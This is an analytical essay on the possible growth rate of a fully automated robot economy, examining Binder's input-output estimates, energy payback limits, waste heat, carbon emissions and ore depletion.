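With a half-year lag and half of output reinvested, the first doubling at emergency hours takes 4.3 years and the second takes 2.3. Taking apart unneeded buildings and equipment for parts saves a few months at most, since people are still using most buildings and equipment.

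The doublings get shorter because the economy gradually acquires the industries it needs, even though no technology improves. A few shortening doublings in a real robot economy therefore would not prove that learning was outpacing depletion. Depletion might already be under way, with its effect hidden by the changing mix of industries.

The slow start also reduces the disagreement with Moll and Imas, whose forecast covers only the next 10 to 15 years. Binder's four years begin only when machines can do all the work, which might not happen until the mid-2030s.

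### Why older methods would grow faster

In the third part, Binder drops the assumption that every industry keeps its 2017 mix of inputs, but allows only production methods that exist or once existed. American firms chose their methods to suit expensive workers and low interest rates, and a robot economy would have neither.

Binder considers four changes. Firms could do without offices, payroll services and driver's cabs, which exist only because people work there. They could bring average plants closer to the best ones, which produce about 50% more from the same inputs, though he counts only about a third of that gap as closable. They could build cheaper equipment that wears out sooner, since a machine that lasts 30 years is a negligible part of an economy that doubles every year for most of the machine's life. And they could use more robots and less specialised machinery, because robot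 labour would cost about 8% of a human wage.

If construction is as fast as in today's best projects, removing the facilities for people raises growth to 0.88 per year. All four changes together raise it to about 1.3, so the economy doubles every six or seven months. Binder is most confident about the first change. His upper estimates for cheaper equipment rest on engineering guesses by the AI model Claude, not on data from actual redesigns.

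Binder also calculates from old input-output tables that, with free labour, the American economy of 1947 could have grown more than twice as fast as that of 2017. Over those 70 years, firms replaced workers with machines, so each unit of output needed more capital. In his example, an old steel mill with fifty workers uses less capital per tonne than a modern one with five, so it is the better choice once labour is cheap.

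Binder found 97 industries whose products had changed little enough to compare across the decades. He let each use its cheapest recipe from 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 or 2017, and for heavy industry this was mostly the 1947 recipe. The growth rate was about 1.1 to 1.8 per year, depending on how many products he counted as comparable and which other changes he included. His central range for all these calculations is 1 to 2 per year, or doublings every four to eight months. He did not recalculate the effect of depletion for the new mix of recipes.

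The fall in the maximum growth rate since 1947 might look like direct evidence that bigger economies grow more slowly. The American economy was roughly nine times as large in 2017 as in 1947, a little over three doublings. If the maximum growth rate halved in that time, the shortest possible doubling time lengthened by about a quarter with each doubling, as steep an increase as in the worst of the five imaginary economies at the start of this report.

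But the main cause was probably the price of labour. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) found that in key American sectors, capital's productivity at individual tasks rose at least three percentage points a year faster than labour's. So machines got better at their tasks while the economy came to need more machines overall, which makes sense if they were also taking over tasks from people. In a robot economy there would be no tasks left to take over, but machines could keep getting better at the tasks they do.

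But modern recipes may also need more capital because products are more complex, deposits are poorer or pollution rules are stricter. Binder's comparison does not separate these causes from the effect of wages, so some of the decline could carry over to a robot economy.

### Scale, dollars and consumption

Because the recipes are fixed, a single year's table cannot show whether an economy a thousand times larger would need more or less capital per unit of output. Binder acknowledges that his basic estimate ignores both the savings from larger volumes and the rising cost of extraction. If capital needs fell by 5% with each doubling, an economy that started at 0.79 would double every six months after ten doublings. If they rose by 5%, each doubling would by then take 19 months.

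Comparing countries is one way to check whether an economy's size affects how fast it could grow. Binder repeated the free-labour calculation for 18 rich countries at today's operating hours, with only 45 sectors. Excluding Ireland and Britain, whose data he distrusts, the rates range from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France, with a mean of 0.54. The United States, by far the largest economy, is also at 0.54. New Zealand, about a hundredth of its size, is at 0.64, but Austria and Norway, also small, are at 0.44 and 0.45. Size explains little of the variation. This is a weak check, however, because small countries import much of their machinery from large ones and so benefit from the larger scale of production there.

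In 1945 Leontief used his input-output tables to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points. That shows that recipes stay stable over five years of ordinary growth, but calculations for a robot economy would depend on them staying stable through a thousandfold expansion.

Another objection is that the tables record dollars rather than physical quantities such as tonnes and kilowatt-hours. But a uniform change in price doesn't affect the calculated growth rate. In the two-sector example, if the price of steel doubled, the workshops would spend twice as many dollars on steel for each machine and the mills would need half as much equipment per dollar of steel sold, so the two changes would cancel.

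Prices can still distort the results when they don't reflect physical output. Ireland's rate comes out at 1.14 because multinational companies record profits there that they earn elsewhere. Coarse categories also cause errors. The American rate is 11% lower with 45 sectors than with 398. Binder uses 398 industries for purchases, but the official data on how much capital each industry holds cover only about 70 groups, so every industry in a group gets the same capital figure. This could hide a product that needs unusually large amounts of capital in a group that needs little.

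The von Neumann rate also assumes that people consume nothing, when in fact they consume most of what the economy makes. Binder calculates that an economy reinvesting half its output would double every 20 months. A standard model of how people choose between consuming now and later gives him a growth rate of 0.32 a year, or a doubling every 26 months. Saving makes an even larger difference in a model by the economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde, in which automation brings growth of either 11.7% or 2.2% a year, depending on how saving responds (EconoTimes, *Economist's Automation Model Puts Annual Growth at 11.7% or 2.2%*, 2026).

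The fastest-growing economy makes mostly machinery, metals and buildings for other factories. Some critics also doubt that anyone would want so much output, since nobody needs a new car every other day, but that objection mainly concerns consumer goods. Binder thinks that rivalry would keep reinvestment high. If two countries of equal size could each grow at 0.80 per year, and one reinvested everything while the other reinvested half, the first would produce about twice as much as the other after two years. That gives governments and companies a reason to reinvest, though voters and shareholders might still prefer to consume more.

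If people consume a constant share of output, every doubling is slower by the same amount. Doublings lengthen over time only if that share rises as people get richer. In Binder's model of the transition, the share falls. When consumption stays at today's level while output grows, the reinvested share passes 60% by the second year and approaches 90% by the fourth. This is another reason the early doublings get shorter.

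## Calculations from physics: energy payback, waste heat and pollution

Input-output tables describe methods that factories already use, but physics also applies to methods nobody has tried. However advanced its machines are, a robot economy has to spend energy on building power plants, and this limits how fast it can grow. Nearly all the energy it uses ends up as heat, which limits how large it can get while Earth stays habitable.

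### Why payback time limits growth

An energy system's payback time is how long it must run to produce the energy that went into building it. Suppose a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 megajoules a day, so it pays back in ten days. An economy that spent all its energy on more panels would add a tenth to its stock each day and double it in about seven days. The doubling time is shorter than the payback time because new panels help to build others as soon as they start working. As formulas:

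growth rate ≤ 1 ÷ energy payback time

doubling time ≥ 0.69 × energy payback time

Cheaper robots or steel can't get around this, because the panels would still reproduce at the same speed.

In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4*, Binder similarly calculates how long each American industry's capital takes to produce enough output to replace itself, including everything its suppliers use. At emergency hours, and without the facilities that exist only for workers, machine-tool makers need 29 days, steel mills 18 and computing hardware 10. Power generation needs about 30 days with today's mix of sources. If the whole economy ran on electricity from today's solar farms, it would need 1.6 years.

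A gas-fired power station takes little energy to build but needs fuel for as long as it runs, while a solar farm needs no fuel but uses almost all the energy it requires before it delivers any power. An energy payback time of 1.6 years rules out doublings shorter than 13 months. With every other industry included, the growth rate falls from 1.15 per year with today's energy mix (a doubling every seven months) to 0.48 with solar (every 17 months).

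If energy were free, growth with today's mix would rise only from 1.15 to about 1.5 per year, because machine tools and steel would then limit it.

A critic who commented on the Forethought note thought that energy payback alone ruled out doublings of less than a year for solar-powered factories. The critic cited a review that put the payback time of solar panels at one to four years, depending on the technology, and a study that found a payback time of about half a year for a wind turbine in Brazil. Neither estimate included storage, which aluminium smelters and chip factories need because they can't tolerate a long shutdown. The critic expected each doubling to take years once storage and the factories themselves were included.

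By the formula above, a payback time of one to four years allows doubling times of eight months to 2.8 years, so the critic's "hard limit" of a year is slightly too strict. However, many published payback times count a panel's output as all the fuel that a power station would have burned to make the same electricity. An all-electric economy can use only the electricity, so those figures are too short for this purpose. Binder's 1.6 years lies within the critic's range, so the two roughly agree for present panels.

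Another commenter replied that no law of physics requires future panels to have a payback time of a year, since plants such as duckweed can double in a few days. The critic accepted this but expected fragility to set the limit, because a panel that can't survive a windstorm is useless.

### A power system that lasts one year

Most of the material in today's solar panels is there to keep them working outdoors for decades. An economy that doubles every few months gains little from such durability, so Binder designs every part of a power system to last one year. The panel is a plastic film, similar to the sheeting farmers lay over soil, that machines unroll and staple to the ground. It weighs about 100 grams per square metre, roughly a hundredth as much as a glass panel. Its active layers are perovskites, a family of light-absorbing crystals, and each is half a thousandth of a millimetre thick.

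Making one square metre takes about 4.1 megajoules. At a sunny site it would average 40 watts over day and night, so it would generate that much energy in a little over a day. Cables, converters, batteries and transmission lines need much more energy, and the total depends on how far the power has to travel.

| Distance from panels to users | Payback without storage | Payback with storage |
|---|---|---|
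| 0 km | 1.7 days | 4.3 days |
| 100 km | 2.7 days | 4.8 days |
| 500 km | 6.7 days | 7.2 days |
| 1,000 km | 12.3 days | 10.4 days |
| 3,000 km | 43.1 days | 28.4 days |

Longer power lines need more aluminium and steel, and more solar panels to make up for transmission losses. At long distances, batteries save energy overall, because a line without them is idle at night and needs about 2.5 times as much conductor to carry the midday peak.

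These figures leave out the energy that goes into smelters and factories. In a slow-growing economy this hardly matters, because a factory spreads its construction energy over decades of output. If the economy doubles every week or two, most factories are only days or weeks old. Building a cell that smelts aluminium takes 2.6 terajoules, and making the aluminium it produces in a year takes 62, so the cell has to run for 16 days before the energy that has passed through it matches the energy in it. Binder adds up 36 such processes. For a 1,000 km grid with storage, and with time measured in days, he gets:

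growth rate × (10.4 + 154 × growth rate) = 1

The 10.4 is the payback time from the table, and the 154 accounts for the factories. The solution is a growth rate of 0.054 per day, or a doubling every 13 days. Without the factories, the doubling time would be about seven days.

Lags lengthen the doubling time from 13 days to 16, because smelting, rolling and assembly take a day or two in total and most plants take two or three weeks to build. Loading, storage and transport could matter more, since materials pass through two or three such links between the mine and the finished grid. Under the lag equation from the previous section, and with the factories left out, the 1,000 km grid could double every 9 days if materials never waited, every 10 days if they waited one day at each link, every 15 if they waited five and every 19 if they waited ten.

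Binder tested four designs, with and without storage and with power carried either 0 or 1,000 km. With factories and lags included, the shortest doubling time for each design was between about ten days and a month, even with a twelve-day wait at every link.

Nobody has built any of this. The required perovskite cells are not in mass production, and the batteries rely on a catalyst that must last a year but has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests. Binder worked out the design and the size of the factories with help from the AI model Claude. He warns against taking the precise numbers too seriously, but thinks a payback of around ten days is fairly robust because the energy needed is spread over many materials. The 1,000 km design still doubled in 32 days when he gave the factories today's capital intensity, which supports his view. Even if the true payback were ten times his estimate, energy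 would allow a doubling every ten weeks. He thinks complex products with long supply chains, such as robots, vehicles and chips, are more likely to hold growth back.

### Does the payback limit tighten with size?

A panel's payback time doesn't depend on how many other panels exist, so this limit does not by itself make doublings longer. It could do so if factories stayed where they are while panels spread to sites further away. Increasing the distance from 500 km to 3,000 km would raise the payback time from 7 days to 28. Building new factories beside the new panels would avoid most of the increase.

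Shortages of some elements could also slow growth. Binder calculates that a system supplying 100 terawatts, about five times present world energy use, would exhaust known reserves of iodine and caesium. Seawater contains plenty of iodine, and he thinks designs without caesium should be possible. On his figures, copper would run out at about 1,700 terawatts, because the system needs 884 million tonnes per 1,000 terawatts and the world's identified resources are about 1,500 million tonnes. That is less than a third of what all the land could supply, although he writes that copper would become a constraint only when panels covered most of the world's land.

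The one-year lifetime makes this worse, because the economy would have to recycle its whole power system every year. At 1,000 terawatts, if each cycle lost 5% of the copper, replacing it would take 44 million tonnes a year, about twice what the world's mines produce now. A copper shortage might not stop growth, since builders could use more aluminium, but it would make the minimal design heavier.

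Learning, by contrast, shortens the payback time, but only up to a limit. Thermodynamics sets a minimum energy for turning ore into metal or oil into plastic, and present processes use three to four times the minimum for the materials in this design. The payback time of the 1,000 km grid with storage therefore can't fall below about three days. Getting from today's 1.6 years to ten days would take nearly six halvings, or about 17 doublings if the energy needed for construction halved every three doublings. The economy would run out of sunlight after about nine doublings. By then the payback time would be about ten weeks, unless AI engineers had gone straight to something like Binder's design.

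### Counting the doublings

Davidson and Hadshar's ceiling of 5% of sunlight, or about 10,000 terawatts, leaves room for energy use to double roughly nine times. This number barely depends on the estimate of present energy use. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) puts energy use in 2022 at 180,000 terawatt-hours, an average of about 20 terawatts. Starting from 20 terawatts instead of 18 removes about a fifth of a doubling.

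Haqq-Misra and colleagues, in *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2024), get almost the same number of doublings from different figures. They compare present energy use of 6 × 10²⁰ joules a year with 3 × 10²³ for a civilisation that uses all the energy available to its planet, a factor of 500. Their limit comes from a scale that the astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed in 1964. Like Davidson and Hadshar's limit, it is about a twentieth of the sunlight reaching the Earth. Using all of that sunlight would add only four doublings.

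The Forethought note also gives a much larger count of doublings, for humanoid robots. Davidson and Hadshar start from the fewer than 100,000 made so far and end at 10¹⁴, each using 100 watts, as a human body does. That is a roughly billionfold increase, or about 30 doublings. They use it to estimate how cheap robots would become through experience, and on that basis expect doubling times of days or less before growth reaches the ceiling. But the energy system and the steel and construction industries are already large and have only about nine doublings left, so they have far less room to improve through experience.

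Using energy more efficiently would allow more growth within the same ceiling. Switching from fuel to electricity adds one or two doublings by itself. In *Limits to economic growth* (2022), the physicist Thomas Murphy notes that world energy use has grown by about 2% a year and economic output by about 3%, because the energy used per dollar of output falls by about 1% a year. At that ratio, nine doublings of energy use would support 13 or 14 doublings of output.

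Murphy doubts that this can last. Electric motors are already 80–90% efficient, and LED lamps are within a factor of three of the theoretical limit. He expects most uses of energy to improve by much less than a factor of ten. According to Binder, the best iron and aluminium plants are within a factor of two of the thermodynamic minimum, and their efficiency has barely changed in decades. An economy that makes mainly metal and machinery would therefore gain less from efficiency than one that can shift towards services.

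This difference explains why some economists are less worried about the ceiling. *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth* (2025), by researchers at the University of Chicago, models economies in which productivity rises and people substitute away from scarce resources. Across plausible assumptions, waste heat either never constrains growth or does so only after a few hundred years. But incomes in the model grow slowly and can come from services, so we can learn little from it about a robot economy that reinvests its output in machines and would reach the same energy use within a decade.

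### Waste heat

Almost all the energy people use ends up as heat, whether it passes through a car engine, a smelter or a computer, but this waste heat is now a minor cause of warming. People use twenty terawatts, which is about 0.04 watts per square metre when spread over the Earth's 510 trillion square metres. Balbi and Lingam compare this with 2.7 watts per square metre from the greenhouse gases people have added to the air.

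After a hundredfold increase, which takes between six and seven doublings, waste heat would be about 4 watts per square metre. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air has roughly the same effect. Balbi and Lingam estimate the warming from the balance between the heat that reaches the Earth's surface and the heat that escapes to space:

warming = 288 × [(1 + Q ÷ 238)^¼ − 1]

Q is the waste heat and 238 is the sunlight the Earth absorbs, both in watts per square metre, and 288 is the average surface temperature in kelvin. The fourth root appears because the heat a planet radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature, which limits the warming. The formula holds ice, clouds and water vapour constant, but warming would change all three. Climate scientists include those changes in their usual estimate that doubling carbon dioxide eventually warms the Earth by about 3°C, and the last column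 below applies the same sensitivity to waste heat. Its bottom two entries are far beyond any warming researchers have been able to check.

| Doublings from today | Heat released | Heat per square metre | Warming, simple formula | Warming with climate feedbacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 TW | 0.04 W | 0.01°C | 0.03°C |
| 5 | 640 TW | 1.3 W | 0.4°C | 1°C |
| 7 | 2,560 TW | 5 W | 1.5°C | 4°C |
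| 8 | 5,120 TW | 10 W | 3°C | 8°C |
| 9 | 10,240 TW | 20 W | 6°C | 15°C |

Balbi and Lingam cite models in which rapid warming of about 6°C causes biodiversity to collapse worldwide, and an estimate that 12°C would leave large parts of the Earth too hot for humans and most other mammals. If the energy came from nuclear or fossil sources, warming at the ceiling of nine doublings would reach or exceed these thresholds.

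Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge the problem in a footnote to the Forethought note, writing that the Earth would become uninhabitable if it produced significantly more energy than it receives from the sun. But the danger would come much sooner. At about 2,000 terawatts, just over 1% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, waste heat would warm the planet as much as doubling carbon dioxide would.

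Murphy calculates that if energy use grew 2.3% a year, or tenfold each century, the Earth's surface would reach the boiling point of water in just over 400 years. He presents this as proof that such growth can't continue, not as a forecast. Energy use would double between 13 and 14 times over that period, so an economy that doubled its energy use every year would produce the same increase in 13 to 14 years.

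### Why solar power adds less heat

A reactor or a coal plant releases energy that would otherwise have stayed in the uranium or coal, so all of it is new heat. With a typical reactor, each watt of electricity comes with about three watts of heat, two at the plant and one where someone uses the power. Sunlight turns into heat anyway when it hits the ground, and a solar panel only delays this. The panel adds heat only if it is darker than the ground it covers, because it then absorbs light that the ground would have reflected back to space.

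Balbi and Lingam find that a perfectly black and perfectly efficient panel would add about 30% as much heat as a nuclear or fossil source of the same power. They call this a lower bound, and real panels do worse. The heat added per watt of electricity is roughly:

(share of light the ground reflects − share the panel reflects) ÷ panel efficiency

A solar panel that reflects 10% of sunlight and turns 20% into electricity adds 1.25 watts of heat per watt of electricity on desert sand that reflects 35%. The same panel adds half a watt on grassland that reflects 20%, and almost nothing on dark ground. Panels therefore warm the planet most in deserts, which are also the sunniest sites.

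Panels on all the world's land would supply about 6,000 terawatts. If the land reflected 20% of the light on average, the panels would add about 6 watts of heat per square metre of the Earth's surface, about 1.5 times as much as doubling carbon dioxide would. Reactors supplying the same electricity would add about 35 watts per square metre. Electricity supply could therefore double between two and three more times with solar panels on typical land than with reactors before causing the same heating, but little more than one more time with panels on desert sand. Balbi and Lingam caution that panels also affect local climate in other ways, some warming and some cooling, and that nobody knows their combined effect on a very large scale.

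### Carbon dioxide

Carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, while waste heat stops warming the planet soon after the machines stop. Total emissions of carbon dioxide therefore matter more than the yearly rate. People now emit about 38 billion tonnes a year from fossil fuels. If emissions doubled every year along with the economy, they would total about 380 billion tonnes after three years, 1,700 billion after five and 3,500 billion after six. By then the economy would have burned nearly all of today's fossil reserves, which Binder estimates contain about 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon. The coal, oil and gas not yet worth extracting contain at least 7.5 times as much carbon and would last about three more years.

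Climate scientists usually estimate about 0.45°C of warming per 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. The first three years would then add only about 0.2°C to the warming that has already happened. The sixth year alone would add about 0.8°C.

A builder who paid nothing for emissions would have a strong reason to choose fossil fuels. In Binder's model, the economy doubles every seven months with today's energy mix and every 17 months on solar power. The gap is largest at the start, before panels improve. He expects emissions to become a problem long before fuel reserves run out.

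A strict ban on emissions would slow growth without stopping it. Capturing carbon dioxide at a coal plant's chimney uses roughly a quarter of the plant's output, and builders could use solar power instead if it were cheaper. In Binder's figures, the ban could lower the growth rate from 1.15 to no lower than 0.48. After that single drop, doubling times would stay the same or get shorter as solar panels improved.

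### Cooling water

Factories and power plants often get rid of heat by evaporating water. One terawatt of heat evaporates about 13 cubic kilometres of water a year. After five doublings, an economy releasing 640 terawatts would evaporate about 8,200 cubic kilometres a year if it cooled everything this way. That is twice what people now take from rivers and aquifers for all purposes, and about a fifth of what the world's rivers carry to the sea. After eight doublings, it would evaporate more than the rivers carry.

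But well before that, plants could move to the coast and use seawater, or cool themselves with air, which takes bigger equipment but no water. Binder's batteries already use air coolers, which account for about a tenth of the energy needed for the batteries and 2% of that needed for the 1,000 km grid. Fresh water would run short in one river at a time, and each shortage would push builders towards a slightly more expensive method, so the effect on doubling times would be gradual and small.

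### A gradual slowdown or an abrupt stop

Machines tolerate warming much better than people and ecosystems do. A silicon solar panel loses about 0.4% of its output per degree, so 3°C of warming would cut an all-solar economy's power by around 1% and lengthen a one-year doubling by about four days. Warming alone would therefore do little to slow a robot economy, and how much waste heat and carbon dioxide lengthen doublings depends mostly on the limits people impose.

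If producers have to pay for the harm they do, growth slows smoothly but mostly late, so the economy shows little sign of a limit through most of its doublings. Suppose preventing the damage costs 0.1% of output today, and this share doubles whenever the economy does because the damage grows faster than output. If the economy initially doubles in 12 months, its doubling time would still be under 13 months after five doublings, but about 14 after seven, 16 after eight and 24 after nine.

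Without a price, growth would continue at full speed until the damage or an emergency ban stopped it. Murphy draws on *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 report that modelled population, industry and pollution, to argue that delayed feedback leads to overshoot. In that model, people respond to scarcity and pollution decades late, so the economy grows past what it can sustain and then collapses.

The ocean would delay the warming from a robot economy's waste heat, because its upper layer takes years to warm. If waste heat doubled every year, only about a fifth of the warming that the current level would eventually cause would have happened at any given time. If governments waited until waste heat had warmed the Earth by 1°C, they would already be committed to about 5°C even if energy use stopped growing, and that figure would double with each year they spent negotiating while growth continued.

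Commenters on the Forethought note disagreed about whether governments would act in time. One thought that charging for pollution would cost little in such a rich world, but doubted that governments would do it, given their record on climate change. The same commenter worried that competition between states would make restraint impossible, because a country that protected its land and air would fall behind one that did not. They suggested treaties to limit how much nature each state may convert.

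There are ways around the heat limit, but they have drawbacks. Balbi and Lingam mention reflecting sunlight with particles in the air or shades in space, and moving energy-hungry industry off the planet. Offsetting 4 watts per square metre would mean turning away about 1.7% of the sunlight the Earth absorbs, which would cut solar farms' output by about the same share. After eight doublings on nuclear power, the share turned away would have to be about 4%. Balbi and Lingam add that halving the growth rate doubles the time before the Earth becomes too hot but does not change the energy use at which that happens.

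## Price and ore records: has depletion or technology won?

Limits on sunlight and heat would slow a robot economy only in its last few doublings, but poorer ore could slow it from the start. With fixed methods, each tonne of metal would cost more as the best deposits ran out. Better exploration, bigger machines and new chemistry counteract this by making any given deposit cheaper to mine. Metal prices reflect the net effect, while ore grades, the percentage of metal in the rock, show how far miners have already moved to poorer ore.

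### Three centuries of prices

Schwerhoff and Stuermer (2015), in *Non-Renewable Resources, Extraction Technology and Endogenous Growth*, collected data on output and prices for 65 minerals and fuels, which now run from 1700 to 2018. World extraction rose more than 6,000-fold in that time, from 3.3 million tonnes a year to 21 billion, while the world economy grew about 190-fold. Adjusted for inflation, most of the prices show no trend. The main exceptions are oil and gas, whose prices have risen since the 1970s, probably because the exporters' cartel OPEC gained power over the market.

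Jacks (2024), in *From boom to bust*, finds that real commodity prices have risen modestly, by 41% since 1900, when each commodity is weighted by the value of its 1975 production. The data cover 42 commodities, including crops and livestock, from 1850 to 2023. An earlier version used 2011 values and found a 252% rise since 1900, according to *160-year study of real commodity prices sees beginning of the end*. Oil probably explains much of the gap, because it made up a larger part of the total in 2011. Schwerhoff and Stuermer's index weights all 65 resources equally, so oil counts no more than tin.

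For a robot economy, the price rise per doubling matters more than the rise per year. The world economy has doubled about five times since 1900, so Jacks's two figures are equivalent to roughly 7% and 29% per doubling. If materials start at 5% of the cost of new capacity, then after ten more doublings, each doubling would take about 5% longer than at the start if prices rose 7% per doubling, and nearly 60% longer if they rose 29%.

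These studies compare the prices of raw materials with those of consumer goods. In a robot economy, the relevant comparison would be with machines, which have been getting cheaper relative to consumer goods for decades. A metal whose real price has stayed flat has therefore probably become more expensive relative to the machines that mine it.

### The Simon–Ehrlich bet

In 1980 the economist Julian Simon offered to bet that raw materials would not become more expensive. The biologist Paul Ehrlich, who expected population growth to exhaust them, accepted and chose $200 worth each of chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten. By 1990 the same quantities cost $1,003.93, according to Cato Unbound's *Resources Are More Abundant Than Ever, and People Are the Reason* (2021). Had they kept pace with inflation, they would have cost about $1,580. Their real price had fallen by 36%, and Ehrlich posted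 Simon a cheque for the difference, $576.07.

Simon was also lucky with the date. Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2009), in *Luck or Skill?*, reran the bet from every possible starting year between 1900 and 2007. Ehrlich would have won 61% of the 98 ten-year bets, with an average gain of 10.5%, and 59% of the 83 bets that lasted 25 years. The decade of the actual bet was one of the 15 worst for Ehrlich.

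Hannah Ritchie's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (Our World in Data, 2025) gives a more even result. It looks at each metal separately in each calendar decade and finds that Simon and Ehrlich would each have won about half the time. Except for chromium, the metals' prices were not much different from those in 1900.

Part of the disagreement comes from how price changes are averaged. If tin doubles in price and copper halves, $200 of each becomes $500 in total, a gain of 25%, even though the two changes are equal and opposite. A basket of metals with volatile prices therefore tends to gain value even when the typical price isn't changing, which favoured Ehrlich when Kiel and colleagues reran the bet.

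Ten years is too short for this question. Commodity prices move in cycles of 10 to 35 years, so the outcome of a ten-year bet depends mostly on where in the cycle it starts. The most recent cycle Jacks identifies began in 1996, peaked in 2010 and was near its trough in 2023.

### Prices in 2026

Copper shows that price is a noisy signal of depletion. Its price rose more than 43% in 2025 and reached $13,000 a tonne in London for the first time in January 2026, after accidents and stoppages at big mines in Indonesia and the Democratic Republic of the Congo (*Copper price hits new record of $13,000 in London*). It rose to a record $14,779 on 8 September (Mining Weekly, *Copper set to test $15 000 as investors await US data, tariff clarity*, 2026).

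Copper then fell 15.4% in New York in November alone, its largest monthly fall since 2011, according to Morningstar's *Comex Copper Ends the Month 15.43% Lower at $5.4620* (2026). MiningMX's *Copper enters bear market as tariff fears and tech slump rattle demand* (2026) attributes the fall to worries about American tariffs, falling technology shares and doubts about demand from AI. On 4 December, copper was about $12,051 a tonne in London and tin was $39,865, according to the Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻's *LME伦铜跌幅扩大，现跌3.0%，最新报12050.92美元/吨* (2026). Copper had lost almost a fifth of its value in three months, although the ore had not changed.

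Other metals were much cheaper in late December, when nickel was $15,660 a tonne, zinc $3,118 and aluminium $2,955 (Business Recorder, 2025).

### Falling ore grades

For copper, technology and depletion have roughly cancelled out. Copper ore contained about 2% copper on average in 1900 and contains about 0.5% now, so miners have to dig and crush 200 tonnes of ore for each tonne of copper instead of 50. Since the world produces about 40 times as much copper a year as in 1900, it processes roughly 160 times as much ore. The real price of copper is nevertheless close to its 1900 level, so the cost of handling a tonne of ore must have fallen to about a quarter of what it was then.

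Falling ore grades overstate depletion somewhat, because better technology lets miners work poorer ore that they would once have left in the ground. But richer ore is also running out. Binder cites studies showing that copper mines now work ore about as poor as the average known deposit, and that grades at Chilean mines fell by a quarter between 2003 and 2013. Energy use at those mines rose 46% over the same decade, partly because they produced more copper.

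Reserves, the deposits that miners can profitably extract with current methods, have grown despite mining. The world had 19 billion tonnes of iron ore reserves in 1950, mined 37.6 billion tonnes over the next 50 years and had 140 billion tonnes of reserves in 2000, according to the Hoover Institution. Companies have little reason to look for ore they will not need for decades, so reserves show how far ahead they have planned rather than how much metal exists.

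Schwerhoff and Stuermer offer an explanation for why neither depletion nor technology has won over the long run. Geologists generally find much more metal in poor rock than in rich rock. Each further cut in the grade that miners can use takes more research than the last, but it also makes a larger amount of metal available. In their model the two effects cancel exactly, so a dollar of research always adds the same amount of metal and the price stays constant however much the economy uses.

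The formula behind this result is too crude for forecasting. It makes the total metal mined so far proportional to the logarithm of the grade that miners have reached. If average grades are a fair guide, total copper extraction should have grown by only about a third as grades fell from 2% to 0.5%, but it grew many times over. At lower grades the formula may instead overestimate how much metal is left, because it assumes that poorer rock always holds more metal, down to a grade of zero.

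### The next tenfold expansion

An appendix to *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates how much more capital mines would need per tonne if the economy and cumulative extraction both grew to two, five or ten times today's level. Binder assumes that capital rises in inverse proportion to the ore grade, because halving the grade doubles the amount of rock needed per tonne. The estimates leave out better technology, substitutes and seabed mining.

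| Capital per unit of output, relative to today | Economy 2 times as large | 5 times | 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Aluminium | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Copper | 1.4 | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| (Grade of the poorest copper ore in use) | (0.37%) | (0.25%) | (0.15%) |
| Nickel | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| Dysprosium, a rare earth | 1.7 | 4.0 | 7.0 |
| Coal | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| Natural gas | 1.3 | 2 | 3–4 |
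| Oil | 2 | Not possible | Not possible |

Steel makes up most of the metal in a fast-growing economy, and iron is among the metals least affected by depletion because its best ores are only about twice as rich as its worst. Nickel has few rich deposits left. The powerful electric motors that robots need have magnets containing dysprosium, which occurs mixed with other rare earths that nobody wants in such quantities. Miners would have to dig up 50 to 100 times as much unwanted material as dysprosium and stockpile or discard the excess. Motors without rare earths exist, but their ordinary magnets store only about a tenth as much energy.

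A tenfold expansion is just over three doublings, and sunlight allows eight or nine. On these figures, the capital needed per tonne rises with each doubling by about 43% for copper and 11% for iron. If those rates held for nine doublings, copper mines would need 25 times as much capital per tonne and iron mines 2.5 times as much. But by the input-output calculations, the change in copper would add only about a month to a doubling, because copper mining is a small part of the total.

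### The mineralogical barrier

The rates might not hold. In 1976 the geologist Brian Skinner argued that scarce metals such as copper, nickel, zinc and tin occur in two forms. Some of the metal sits in separate mineral grains, which mills can crush and float out of the rock. The rest is scattered through ordinary rock, where metal atoms replace other atoms inside the crystals. Extracting it would mean breaking down the whole rock chemically, which would take an estimated 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. For copper, the grade below which most of the metal is in this second form, known as Skinner's barrier, is thought to be near 0.1%.

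Binder's tenfold economy would be mining copper ore of 0.15%, below the 0.2% that he considers the practical floor for conventional mills. He writes that smooth extrapolation probably breaks down at this point. Nobody knows whether the barrier is real. Schwerhoff and Stuermer note that a large 2008 study of copper deposits by the geologist Michael Gerst could neither confirm nor refute it. If capital needs rose as steeply as energy, and producers kept using the same amount of copper, nickel, lead and zinc, an 11-month doubling time would lengthen to about 13 months with a hundredfold increase and to three years or more with a thousandfold one, by the formula from the input-output section.

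Producers would have a strong reason to use less copper long before that. Aluminium conducts 61% as well as copper for the same thickness of wire but has a third of the density, so an aluminium cable that carries the same current is thicker but weighs half as much. At the turn of 2026 a tonne of copper cost roughly four times as much as a tonne of aluminium, so the metal in an aluminium cable already cost about an eighth as much as the copper it would replace. Most overhead power lines already use aluminium. Aluminium motors and transformers are about 1.3 times as large as copper ones.

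Iron, aluminium, silicon and magnesium have no such barrier because they are common in ordinary rock, and aluminium alone makes up about 8% of the crust. But smelting aluminium takes about 15 megawatt-hours per tonne, so a robot economy that used it to replace copper would ease its ore shortage but need more power plants. The sea floor might also supply metal. One region of the Pacific holds an estimated 270 million tonnes of nickel and 230 million tonnes of copper in loose lumps, but by 2025 nobody had mined them commercially, and the international rules for mining them were unfinished.

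### Oil, gas and coal

Fuels are harder to replace, and the long-run rise in prices is clearest for oil. The cheapest oil, from onshore fields in the Middle East, breaks even at about $27 a barrel. Deepwater oil breaks even at $43, North American shale at $55, Canadian oil sands at $65 and Arctic oil at $90.

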